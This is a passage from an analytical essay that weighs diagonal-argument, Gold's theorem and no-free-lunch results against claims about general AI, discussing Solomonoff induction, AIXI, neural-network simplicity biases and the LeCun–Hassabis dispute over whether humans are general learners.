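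Putnam also thought that scientists have a method that escapes the argument. They propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they accept the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, they will end up accepting it. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2019), shows that this doesn't work as an objection to Carnap. If a program generates the proposals, the whole method is computable and has a failing sequence like any other. If the proposals come from somewhere else, a formula like Carnap's can use them too. The same distinction applies to AI laboratories, which keep changing their learning algorithms. The diagonal argument shows that each version fails on some pattern, but it gives a single pattern on which they all fail only if a program determines each new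 version.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, presents E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem about language learning as a game between a learner and its surroundings, which supply sentences of some language in any order. The learner has to settle on the right language and stick with it, without ever being told that a sentence is wrong.

The proof uses an alphabet with one letter, "a". Language 1 has only the sentence "a", language 2 adds "aa", language 3 adds "aaa", and so on. The unlimited language contains every string of a's. A teacher repeats "a" until the learner settles on language 1, then introduces "aa" until it settles on language 2, and so on. If the learner keeps up forever, it hears every sentence of the unlimited language but never settles on it. If it gets stuck at some stage, or jumps to the unlimited language too early, the teacher keeps repeating the sentences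 of the current language, and the learner never learns that language. So no learner can learn every language in this collection.

The proof does not require the learner to be a computer program, so the theorem limits humans just as much. The difficulty lies in telling languages apart, not in the complexity of any one language. Johnson criticizes several cognitive scientists for missing this, and points out that any single language is trivially learnable by a "learner" that always guesses that language, which is reading A again. Gold showed that a program that is also told which strings do not belong to the language can learn every language in a very large class, roughly those that a computer can check using loops whose length it fixes in advance. But even then, no program can learn all the computable languages.

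Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), asked how complex a predictor must be to learn many sequences. He measured the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length in bits of its shortest program. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complex its beginning. But to learn every sequence of complexity up to n, a predictor must have a complexity of about n or more.

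A program can generate a predictor's failing sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the failing sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, its failing sequence must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least n, minus a small constant. Legg also showed that a predictor with complexity only slightly above n can learn all of these sequences.

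The required size is modest. A predictor for every sequence up to a million bits of complexity needs about 125 kilobytes, far less than the weights of a language model. Finding such a predictor is much harder. Legg proved that beyond a certain complexity, which he put at around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a given predictor learns all the sequences it is supposed to learn. He concluded that building very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

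### Keller and Schlereth on AGI

Andreas Keller (2023), in *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, applies the diagonal argument directly to machine learning. A learning algorithm takes in training data and puts out a program. Since one can give every possible set of training data a number, the algorithm in effect turns each number n into a program Pₙ. Keller assumes that these programs take a whole number, always finish, and return a whole number. He then defines a new function:

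f(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1

This function is computable, because one can train on data set n, run the resulting program on the number n, and add 1. But no training data will make the algorithm produce a program that computes f. If data set m did so, then Pₘ(m) would equal Pₘ(m) + 1, which is impossible. Keller concludes that every learning algorithm fails to learn some computable patterns. He defines general intelligence as the ability to discover arbitrary computable regularities in arbitrary data, so by his definition no algorithm has it.

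The proof is correct, but the conclusion about AGI depends on this definition, which has the same scope as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. The proof would not be a problem for an engineer who wants one method that can learn radiology, Portuguese and bookkeeping unless one of these skills contained f, and Keller gives no reason to think that any human skill does.

The proof also depends on the assumption that every program finishes. A system that can write and run its own code may start a program that never stops. If Pₘ(m) never returns a value, then f has no value at m either, and the contradiction disappears. Such a system could run the program for any computable function, although it could not guarantee that it would finish every task. Gold's result shows that it still could not discover every computable function from examples.

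Keller's second argument is that learning is a kind of data compression, and that no algorithm can always find the shortest description of its data. That is true, but a learner does not need the shortest description. A doctor can recognise pneumonia without having the shortest possible description of it.

Keller does not rule out AGI. He thinks that people already go beyond algorithms, which is a separate claim, and that engineers could build a machine that does so too. An outside process would alter the machine from time to time, much as mutations alter organisms. But Keller counts random data as part of a learning algorithm's input. If the alterations also count as input, the machine is another learning algorithm and his proof applies to it. It escapes the proof only if the outside process does something that no program could do, even one with access to random numbers, and Keller does not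 show that mutations would.

Max Schlereth's "infinite choice barrier" (2025) is more ambitious. He defines AGI as an algorithm that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. His theorem concerns any program that always gives an answer, working in a space of problems that no program could list. According to the theorem, for any margin of error, the program misses the best answer to some problem by at least that margin.

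Schlereth's proof relies on Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as "always prints 0". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. Schlereth observes that being nearly optimal on every problem is a property of what a program does. He concludes that no program has it, which does not follow. For example, no general procedure can identify all the programs that always print 0, but such a program can be written in one line.

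As Schlereth states it, the theorem also has counterexamples. For example, a short program can correctly say whether any string of letters has an even number of characters, including the strings in any collection that no program could list. Choosing a harder task, such as the halting problem, would repair the theorem, because every program that always answers is sometimes wrong on that task. But then the theorem counts against AGI only if people can solve the halting problem, or whichever task replaces it. Schlereth says that people can decide where algorithms get stuck, although he grants that they may decide wrongly. A machine can also decide and be wrong, so he is holding machines to a higher standard than people.

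Schlereth draws further conclusions from his barrier, but they are no stronger. He concludes that a program with a fixed set of symbols cannot invent concepts such as relative time. The reply to Roli and colleagues about fixed ontologies applies here too, since Einstein explained relative time in ordinary German and familiar algebra. Schlereth also concludes that learning cannot converge when extreme events are so common that the average is infinite or undefined. But a learner can estimate quantities other than the average. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has no average, yet the median of a growing sample converges to its centre.

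### Learners that are universal in theory

Other theorists have described learners that do succeed on every computable pattern. The oldest is Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prediction method, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable source of 0s and 1s, including random sources such as a biased coin. Each source μ starts with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest description. The method predicts each symbol by taking a weighted average of all the sources' predictions. It then multiplies each source's weight by the probability that source gave to the symbol that appeared, and rescales the weights, so sources that predict badly soon have almost no effect on the average.

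The guarantee follows from the starting weights. Let M be the weighted mixture of all the sources. Whatever sequence x appears, M gives it a probability of at least

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

because μ is one of the sources in the mixture. Suppose μ is a program that prints one fixed sequence, so that it gives this sequence probability 1. Then M gives the sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)). Each time the method thinks the wrong symbol more likely, the right one has a probability of one half at most, and M's probability for the sequence halves or worse. This can happen no more than K(μ) times before the probability falls below the limit. So if the shortest program for a sequence has 1,000 bits, the method makes at most about 1,000 wrong guesses, ever.

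For random sources, the natural measure of error is the squared difference between the method's probability and the true one. The expected total over the whole infinite sequence is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ)

For a source with a 1,000-bit description, this comes to about 350. The average error per symbol therefore shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

Solomonoff induction is consistent with the diagonal argument because it is not computable. No program can list all the computable sources without also including programs that get stuck and never produce another symbol, and no general procedure can remove all the stuck programs. Leonid Levin's version includes them, so a computer can approximate the weighted mixture with estimates that only rise towards the true value.

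This does not get around Putnam's argument, though for a while it seemed to. Sterkenburg points out that a prediction is a ratio of two such mixture values. The estimate of a ratio can go up or down, so the user never knows how far off it is. In practice the user has to stop at some point and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on some sequence.

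Defenders often call Solomonoff induction a gold standard that real systems can approximate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that this gives engineers very little guidance. K(μ) depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions, and for any computable method one can choose a language that makes the method count as an approximation. A computable approximation also loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, its ability to learn everything. Sterkenburg advises accepting that every real learner has an inductive bias and thinking hard about which one to give it.

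Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action in 2000. His theoretical agent, AIXI, gives a weight to every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward across them. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is not computable. A predictor sees what happens next whatever it guessed, so a poor choice of starting weights leads to only a limited number of mistakes. AIXI lacks this protection because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

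Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage a bad choice of starting weights can do. For any computable way of behaving, they give a very large starting weight to an environment that gives zero reward forever after any departure from it. As long as AIXI conforms, this environment is indistinguishable from an ordinary one, so nothing AIXI sees can lower the weight. AIXI therefore never tries anything else, unless conforming promises almost no reward. Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI can get close to the lowest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence if the test uses different weights from the agent, and that any computable behaviour can score close to the highest with suitable weights. Making the agent explore is a partial remedy, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also describes.

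Levin's universal search, from 1973, is a computable method for problems where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives a program of length L bits a fraction 2^(−L) of the computing time, and checks their outputs. If some program solves the problem, universal search solves it too, and takes longer only by a factor that does not depend on the size of the problem. But for a program of 100 bits that factor is about 2^100, or 10^30. In 2002 Hutter published a method for all well-defined problems that cuts the factor to about five. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, which adds computing time that does not depend on the size of the problem but grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Neither method contradicts the diagonal argument, because both start from an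 exact statement of the problem instead of working out a pattern from examples.

### Whether the proof applies to human skills

Legg's paper also describes a more limited universal learner that is computable and short. After seeing n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It takes the first program on its list that has reproduced all the symbols so far and predicts whatever that program prints next. Legg proved that it eventually learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. So reading B is true for this very large class of patterns.

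The predictor is useless in practice because it takes too long to compute. Its guess after 20 symbols takes over four trillion steps. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need 56 days for a guess after 40 symbols and about twelve times the age of the universe for one after 60. Still, the predictor shows that the diagonal argument does not rule out a very broad learner.

The construction also shows what kind of sequence a strong learner fails on. To print each symbol, the program in the construction runs the learner and reverses its guess, so it always takes slightly longer than the learner. A crude learner's failing sequence may have a faster program. For example, a program can print 1, 0, 1, 0 without running the majority predictor. But Legg's predictor learns every sequence that a fast program can print, so any program for its failing sequence must repeatedly exceed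 the limit of 2^n steps. Human skills do not seem to contain such patterns. People produce words and movements at a steady pace, so if their brains work by computation, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the length of the performance, not exponentially.

The proof also requires an infinite sequence. For any finite set of inputs, a program that looks up the right answers in a table will never fail. There are finitely many possible conversations of at most a million characters, so the diagonal argument does not rule out a program that responds well in all of them. The table would be far too large to build, but that is an objection about resources. The proof's definition of learning is also a poor match for what people want from a machine. It counts a predictor as a failure if it is right for the first trillion symbols and wrong forever after, but as a success if it is wrong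 for the first trillion and right forever after.

Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's theorem about arithmetic, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth. This limit doesn't affect calculators in practice, because the truths they can't compute are so far from ordinary use. The diagonal argument probably matters about as little for skills like radiology or Portuguese.

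The proof means that no developer can truthfully promise a system that will learn every pattern, and someone who knows a learner's exact code can construct data that it will fail to learn. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey such theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and draw a similar lesson. Most of the theorems about deduction rest on diagonal arguments, and Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that these results rule out complete guarantees of security. They also warn that some impossibility theorems have hidden assumptions that limit their use.

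If human learning is computable, people have failing sequences too. Suppose a program could simulate a particular woman well enough to predict her next guess. The same three steps would then produce a sequence that she gets wrong at every turn for as long as she keeps playing, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. If human learning is not computable, this construction does not work on her, but Gold's theorem still applies to her.

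## The no-free-lunch theorems and what they assume

The no-free-lunch theorems compare all learners over all possible problems, whereas the diagonal argument constructs a pattern that defeats one given learner. If every problem counts equally, no learner does better on average than any other, or better than random guessing, which sounds even worse for general AI. Critics of AGI rely on two versions of the theorems. David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, published the standard version for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search and optimization in 1997.

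### Eight kinds of oatmeal

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the idea with bowls of oatmeal, and a variant of its example is enough to show the whole proof. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A learner has data on five kinds, all tasty, and has to guess whether each of the other three is tasty (T) or not (N). Those three can turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. The table shows how many of the three guesses each of three learners gets right.

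| Truth about the untasted bowls | Learner that guesses T, T, T | Learner that guesses N, N, N | Learner that guesses T, N, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, T, T | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| T, T, N | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| T, N, T | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| N, T, T | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| T, N, N | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| N, T, N | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| N, N, T | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| N, N, N | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The first learner extends the pattern in the data, the second does the opposite, and the third follows no obvious plan. Any other learner would also average 1.5. Each untasted bowl is tasty in four of the rows and not in the other four, so any guess about it is right in exactly four, whatever the five tasted bowls were like.

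Wolpert's theorem generalizes this count. For any two learners A and B and any data d,

average error of A, given d = average error of B, given d

The theorem is about a learner's average error on inputs outside its training data, with all possible problems weighted equally. If the training inputs counted too, a learner that stored its examples would beat one that did not. The theorem holds when answers are scored as right or wrong, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it can fail under other scoring rules.

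Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation: they hold back some of the data and pick the method that predicts it best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that picking the method that predicts it worst does just as well when averaged over all possible problems. He admits that it is hard to produce a problem on which picking the worst method wins, and that no scientist would want to work that way.

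The 1997 theorem concerns search, in which an algorithm looks for a good option by trying one after another. Imagine three boxes, each of which may or may not hold a coin, so that there are eight arrangements. A person who may open two boxes finds at least one coin in six of the eight, whichever boxes she opens and however the first box influences her second choice. Similarly, all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, provided that they never try the same option twice. A method that looks for the lowest point of a landscape by walking uphill does as well, on this average, as one that walks downhill. Wolpert's formula for the chance that algorithm A gets a particular score after a fixed number of tries is

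P(score | A) = Σ P(f) · D(f, A)

The sum runs over all problems f. P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, and D(f, A) is 1 if A gets that score on f and 0 if it doesn't. Since the algorithm affects only D and the world affects only P, performance depends on how well D matches P.

### A theorem about single problems

A learner's bad average over all problems may not matter to someone who cares about only a few of them. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a sharper result in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. For any learner that sorts inputs into two classes after training on a sample smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a problem that some rule solves perfectly, but on which the learner has at least a 1-in-7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. NTUA's lecture slides *No Free Lunch* give the theorem with these constants, and Hirata (2025),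 in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a proof that a computer can check.

The constants are easy to verify. Suppose the learner gets m examples. Pick 2m inputs, make them equally likely, and consider every way of labelling them. The learner sees at most half of these inputs, and on the others its guesses are wrong half the time on average, as with the oatmeal. Its average error is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼, and on at least one labelling its expected error must be that high. Let p be the probability that its error on that labelling is 1/8 or more. The error is never above 1, so

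1/4 ≤ p · 1 + (1 − p) · 1/8

which gives p ≥ 1/7. Lecture notes from UBC, the University of British Columbia, arrive at the same figure.

The condition about half the inputs nearly always holds. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10^30 possible inputs, and nobody will ever collect half of them. So the theorem applies to every practical machine learning system. It also applies to people, because the count does not depend on how a learner makes its guesses. But the rival that solves the problem can be a program that ignores its data and always gives the right labelling. The theorem therefore does not refute reading A, and it refutes reading B only if reading B covers every possible labelling.

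### How critics use the theorems against AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI is infeasible if it covers everything computable. They cite the 1997 theorem, which they take to mean that no general-purpose algorithm works best on every problem. They then restate it as their argument about spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks, but this is a different argument, because the theorems hold even for learners with unlimited energy. A learner can also be good at every problem people care about without being the best at any problem.

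Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem again to support specialized systems, but it gives specialists no advantage either. Averaged over all possible problems, a system built for proteins performs the same as any other. It does better on proteins if its assumptions suit proteins better, and only facts about proteins can show whether they do. Goldfeder and colleagues also want AI systems to adapt quickly to new tasks by using strong assumptions about the world. Such assumptions are an inductive bias that serves many tasks at once, which a defender of reading B also wants.

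Majumdar uses the theorems to argue that AGI cannot exist if it is defined as the ability to learn any task from data, because a learner that does well on some tasks must do badly on others. This is one of his reasons for insisting that every claim of AGI specify a task distribution and a resource budget, which covers computing, memory, examples, time and the use of outside tools.

His proof that the distribution matters uses only two tasks, one that a system passes and one that it fails. The system counts as general if the distribution contains only the first task, but not if it contains only the second. The proof is correct, but many other terms also depend on conditions. A watch is waterproof only down to some depth, so manufacturers print the depth on the watch. A company that claims AGI could likewise publish its list of tasks and its budget.

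Majumdar's stronger conclusions don't follow from his theorems. He concludes that no system can be guaranteed to meet a fixed standard under every distribution of tasks. But for a finite list of tasks, he proves that a system's lowest average score across all distributions equals its score on its worst task. So a system that does well on every task in the list also does well under every distribution.

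His result on small shifts in the distribution likewise threatens only a system with little margin. If a system must pass 90 percent of its tasks and passes 95 percent, it is disqualified only when a little over 5 percent of the work moves from tasks it passes to tasks it fails.

He also argues that no finite test can settle whether a system is general unless someone restricts the possible distributions. His proof compares a distribution on which the system qualifies, such as one containing only tasks it passes, with another on which it fails more than a tenth of the time. But if a tester drew 100 random tasks from the second distribution, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 1 in 30,000. Only a system close to the pass mark would be hard to judge this way.

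### Almost all labellings have no pattern

The main reply to the theorems is that they give every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings are patternless. To see this, write a labelling of n inputs as a string of n 0s and 1s. The string has a pattern if a program shorter than the string can print it. There are 2 possible programs of one bit, 4 of two bits and so on, which makes fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of up to L bits. Each prints at most one string. So the share of n-bit strings that a program can shorten by k bits or more is less than

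2^(n−k+1) / 2^n = 2^(1−k)

Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself, and fewer than one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter. Among 100-bit strings, fewer than one in 500 trillion has a program half its length.

Averaging over all labellings therefore amounts to assuming that each label is set by a fair coin toss. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, imagine a learner that has seen a million 1s in a row. If all continuations are equally likely, it should still assign 0 and 1 the same probability of coming next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who described this as a universe in which learning is impossible. All learners would unsurprisingly do equally badly in such a universe.

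Goldblum and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem directly from the count of short programs. Take n inputs with random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

CE is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier gives more probability to the right labels, and ln C is the penalty for treating all classes as equally likely. K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, and c is a small constant. With a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier whose shortest program is 10,000 bits long can get its penalty only about 1 percent below ln C. To do much better, its program has to be nearly as long as the list of labels, which amounts to memorising them.

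The data people collect is very different from uniformly random data. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with an ordinary compression program. After they shuffled the data at random, the same program needed 837 megabytes. They put the chance that uniformly random data would compress as well as the reviews did at less than 10^(−1,292,913,987).

### What neural networks prefer

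Even if human skills have patterns, a learner needs a bias that suits those patterns. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks have a general preference for simple patterns. They started with convolutional networks, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels in an image are related. They took tables of data from unrelated fields, such as airline delays, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, so neighbouring pixels had no special relation. The networks still predicted well, and their error on new data was close to a theoretical limit that depends on how far the trained network can be compressed.

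One experiment tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated from short formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The experiment measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the version with 175 billion parameters gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

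Goldblum and colleagues then asked whether this preference exists before training. They had versions of GPT-2 generate 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols each, and scored each sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Truly random sequences averaged 98.36, untrained models about 98.00, and the trained small, medium and large models 60.81, 48.41 and 46.34. They stress that the difference between untrained models and chance is statistically beyond doubt, but it is only about a third of a symbol in a hundred. Nearly all of the preference came from training on human-written text. The score also detects only repetition, and language models of that generation were known for repeating themselves, so a low score may partly reflect a defect.

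Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the theory behind these results. Wilson, who is also one of Goldblum's co-authors, distinguishes two ways of building in a bias. A hard bias rules some solutions out. A soft bias allows every solution but prefers some to others when they fit the data equally well. His running example is fitting a curve with powers of x up to a high order, while charging more for higher powers:

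loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j · w_j², with γ > 1

Here w_j is the coefficient of x^j. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a straight line, even though the model can represent much more complicated curves. If the data have many bends, the model uses the higher powers despite the larger penalty. Wilson compared this model at order 15 with a plain second-order curve and a plain 15th-order curve, on three problems and a range of sample sizes. It did at least as well as both in every case. So its flexibility on hard problems did not make it worse on easy ones, contrary to what people often infer from the no-free-lunch theorems.

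Goldblum and colleagues tried something similar with image classifiers. They combined GoogLeNet, a small network that learns well from small datasets, with ViT, a large one that needs a lot of data. They added a penalty for relying on ViT so that the combination would use it only where it helped. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. ImageNet is by far the largest of the three datasets.

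| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Both, with a preference for GoogLeNet | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combination nearly matched the better network each time, except on CIFAR-100, where it lost three points. Replacing ViT with a different large network eliminated that loss. All three collections are labelled photographs, so the experiment shows that one learner can handle different amounts of data, but not that it can handle tasks requiring different skills.

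Wilson's evidence about different skills is mostly historical. Researchers used to design features by hand for each problem, then used one type of network for images and another for sequences, and now use transformers for nearly everything. He adds that a language model trained only to complete text can forecast time series about as well as models built for that purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that doing well on one kind of problem must mean doing worse on others that people care about. It doesn't show that the preference extends to every skill, and Goldblum and colleagues concede that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world data are like.

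### Who has to justify the bias

Wolpert is unpersuaded by the reply that the real world has patterns. He never claimed that all problems are equally likely in practice. He argues that an uneven distribution of problems does not by itself favor any particular algorithm, since the more common problems might reward a preference for simple patterns or for complicated ones. Averaged over all possible ways of weighting the problems, all learners perform equally well. In his view, researchers who assume that short programs are more likely, and then show that some learners do better, have confirmed the theorem, because their result depends on the assumption.

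Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because giving all possible problems equal weight is also an assumption, and he has not justified it. They see little reason to believe that any distribution over possible problems governs the universe. They keep only the weaker result that for every learner that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it fails and another such learner succeeds.

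But many standard methods use more than the data. One common method takes the data and a "model", which here means a set of candidate rules, and returns the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the data. With enough data, this choice does nearly as well as the best candidate in the set, if the set is not too rich. A method that picked the candidate with the most errors would have no such guarantee. So learning theory can justify a method relative to whatever model the user supplies without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorems. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same distinction and concludes that no model has an absolute justification.

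This defends machine learning against the charge that its methods are arbitrary, but it is a weaker defence of AGI. If a person must supply a suitable model for each new skill, the person is doing part of the learning. If the machine chooses the model, the machine as a whole works from data alone and has a bias of its own. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that choosing a model takes relatively little data. If a program picks the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, its estimate of the winner's error will be off by less than 3.4 percentage points, with a probability above 99 percent. (Their formula gives 2.4.) The program can still do no better than the best of its 100 million models.

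Sterkenburg and Grünwald also borrow a point from the philosopher Elliott Sober about David Hume, who doubted that past experience can justify any prediction. Sober accused Hume of wrongly inferring "there is one assumption that every inference from experience needs" from "every inference from experience needs some assumption". Going from reading A to reading B makes the same mistake. A scientist can use a different assumption for each inquiry, but someone who builds a general learner needs one bias that works for many skills. The machine only needs that bias to be right. The builder doesn't have to prove in advance that it is, just as nobody can prove in advance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

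### Learners that succeed everywhere in the end

Some learners approach the lowest possible error on any problem as they get more examples, a property statisticians call universal consistency. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that a simple method called nearest neighbours has this property. The method finds the stored examples most similar to a new case and takes a majority vote among them. The result holds if the number of voting examples grows with the total, but more slowly, and if the examples are independent draws from one fixed source, which can be any source.

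Stone's result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because Stone fixes the source and then lets the number of examples grow without limit. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David instead fix the number of examples and then find a source on which the learner does badly with that many. In 1982 Luc Devroye showed that for any learner and any number of examples, there is a source that some rule predicts perfectly but on which the learner does barely better than a coin toss.

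*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, 2020) sorts classes of rules by how fast a learner's error can fall when the true rule belongs to the class. Only three speeds are possible. The error can fall exponentially, so that each fixed batch of extra examples cuts it by the same factor. It can fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so that halving the error takes twice as many. Or it can fall arbitrarily slowly, so that no speed, however slow, can be guaranteed. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves a similar result for more than two labels. It also notes that every class of rules is learnable in this sense, so the worst case is arbitrarily slow learning rather than unlearnability.

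Reading B is true in a weak sense, even for a scope much wider than human skills. One short program, nearest neighbours, will eventually learn any fixed relation between inputs and labels as well as any learner could. This is consistent with the diagonal argument, because there each new symbol depends on the learner's last guess, so the symbols are not independent draws from a fixed source. But nobody would call nearest neighbours AGI, since it may take longer to learn a relation than the universe will last. For a practical learner, the number of examples needed matters, and that depends on its bias.

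### How broad the bias could be

Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues both use a formula that puts a price on breadth. Before the learner sees any data, its bias gives each rule h a weight P(h), and the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on n examples + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Suppose we want the last term to be at most 0.05, with δ = 0.01. A bias that gives equal weight to all 2^1000 labellings of 1,000 inputs would need about 140,000 examples, 140 times the number of inputs. Such a bias is useless for generalizing, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

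A bias can cover a very large number of skills without being that broad. If each of a million skills has a specialized bias that lets a learner acquire it from a reasonable number of examples, those biases can be combined into one, each with a millionth of the total weight. This raises ln(1/P(h)) for every rule by at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. By the formula, the combined learner needs at most about 2,800 more examples for each skill than the specialist did. If the right rule makes no errors, a tighter version of the formula cuts this to about 280. For a billion skills, these limits would be only 50% higher, because they grow with the logarithm of the number of skills.

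So for any finite list of skills, if a separate learner can master each from a modest amount of data, one learner can master them all from slightly more. The calculation leaves out computing time, which could be enormous if the learner had to try a million biases one by one. A few hundred extra examples would also be a lot for a skill that people learn from a dozen. A practical learner would need a bias that exploits what the skills have in common, so that learning one helps with the next.

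A preference for short programs is probably too weak for this, since what counts as short depends on the programming language, and a network may start with little preference, as the untrained GPT-2 models did. Wilson thinks transformers acquire much of their bias during training, when they "learn to learn" from large amounts of data. Human skills are a promising target for such a bias because they must have patterns. Otherwise, people couldn't learn them from far fewer situations than they go on to handle.

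## Whether human beings are themselves general learners

Defenders of general AI often answer all these impossibility arguments at once by pointing to people. Their reasoning, the existence argument, has four steps:

1. A human being can learn any of an enormous range of skills.
2. A human being is a physical system.
3. So a physical system with that range is possible, because one exists.
4. So engineers could, at least in principle, build another.

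Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone, because a thing can exist without anyone being able to build it, as stars do. Step 4 also needs the premise that engineers can reproduce whatever a brain does, which Landgrebe and Smith deny because they think mathematics cannot adequately model human intelligence. But steps 1 to 3 are useful even without step 4, because they expose arguments that prove too much. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to brains as well as computers, and a brain also has a finite supply of energy to spread over its tasks. If either fact ruled out a learner with a broad range, it would rule out people. A critic therefore has to name a relevant difference between brains and machines or deny step 1. LeCun is the best-known person to deny step 1, although he doesn't do so to show that AI will fail.

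### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025), Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis, posting "Demis is right," according to Webull.

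Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as competence across all computable environments. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the tasks it learns from. But he argued that a general system's design would, in theory, let it learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Some Turing machines can run any program.

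A person with enough paper can also run any program by following its instructions one at a time. At one instruction per second, she would need about 32 years to do what a processor that carries out a billion instructions per second does in one second. Following instructions is not the same as learning, because somebody else had to write the program. If learning means working out a pattern from examples, Hassabis's claim is too strong. If brains are computable, the diagonal argument applies to them too, and extra time, memory and data do not get around it. The claim could be true in the weaker sense that a brain would eventually learn any fixed relation from independent examples, but the simple nearest-neighbours method does that too, so this would not show that brains are unusually capable learners.

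His distinction between general and universal intelligence is also less clear than it looks, because "anything computable" is exactly the scope of universal intelligence. The only remaining difference is between being able to do anything computable and being able to learn to do it. In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, denied that they had confused the two and said that people have neither ability. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, but think it would not matter if brains were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

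### Counting the tasks a brain could do

LeCun had given the calculation behind this claim years earlier, in the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a conversation with the host Lex Fridman. Suppose that each of the million fibres in one optic nerve is either on or off. A visual task, such as spotting a cat, then amounts to answering yes or no to every possible pattern of on and off. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 patterns. Each can get either answer, so the number of possible tasks is

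2^(2^1,000,000) ≈ 2^(10^301,030)

LeCun says that the visual cortex, which processes sight, can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks, and concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized". In the transcript he gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of tasks, but that is the number of patterns.

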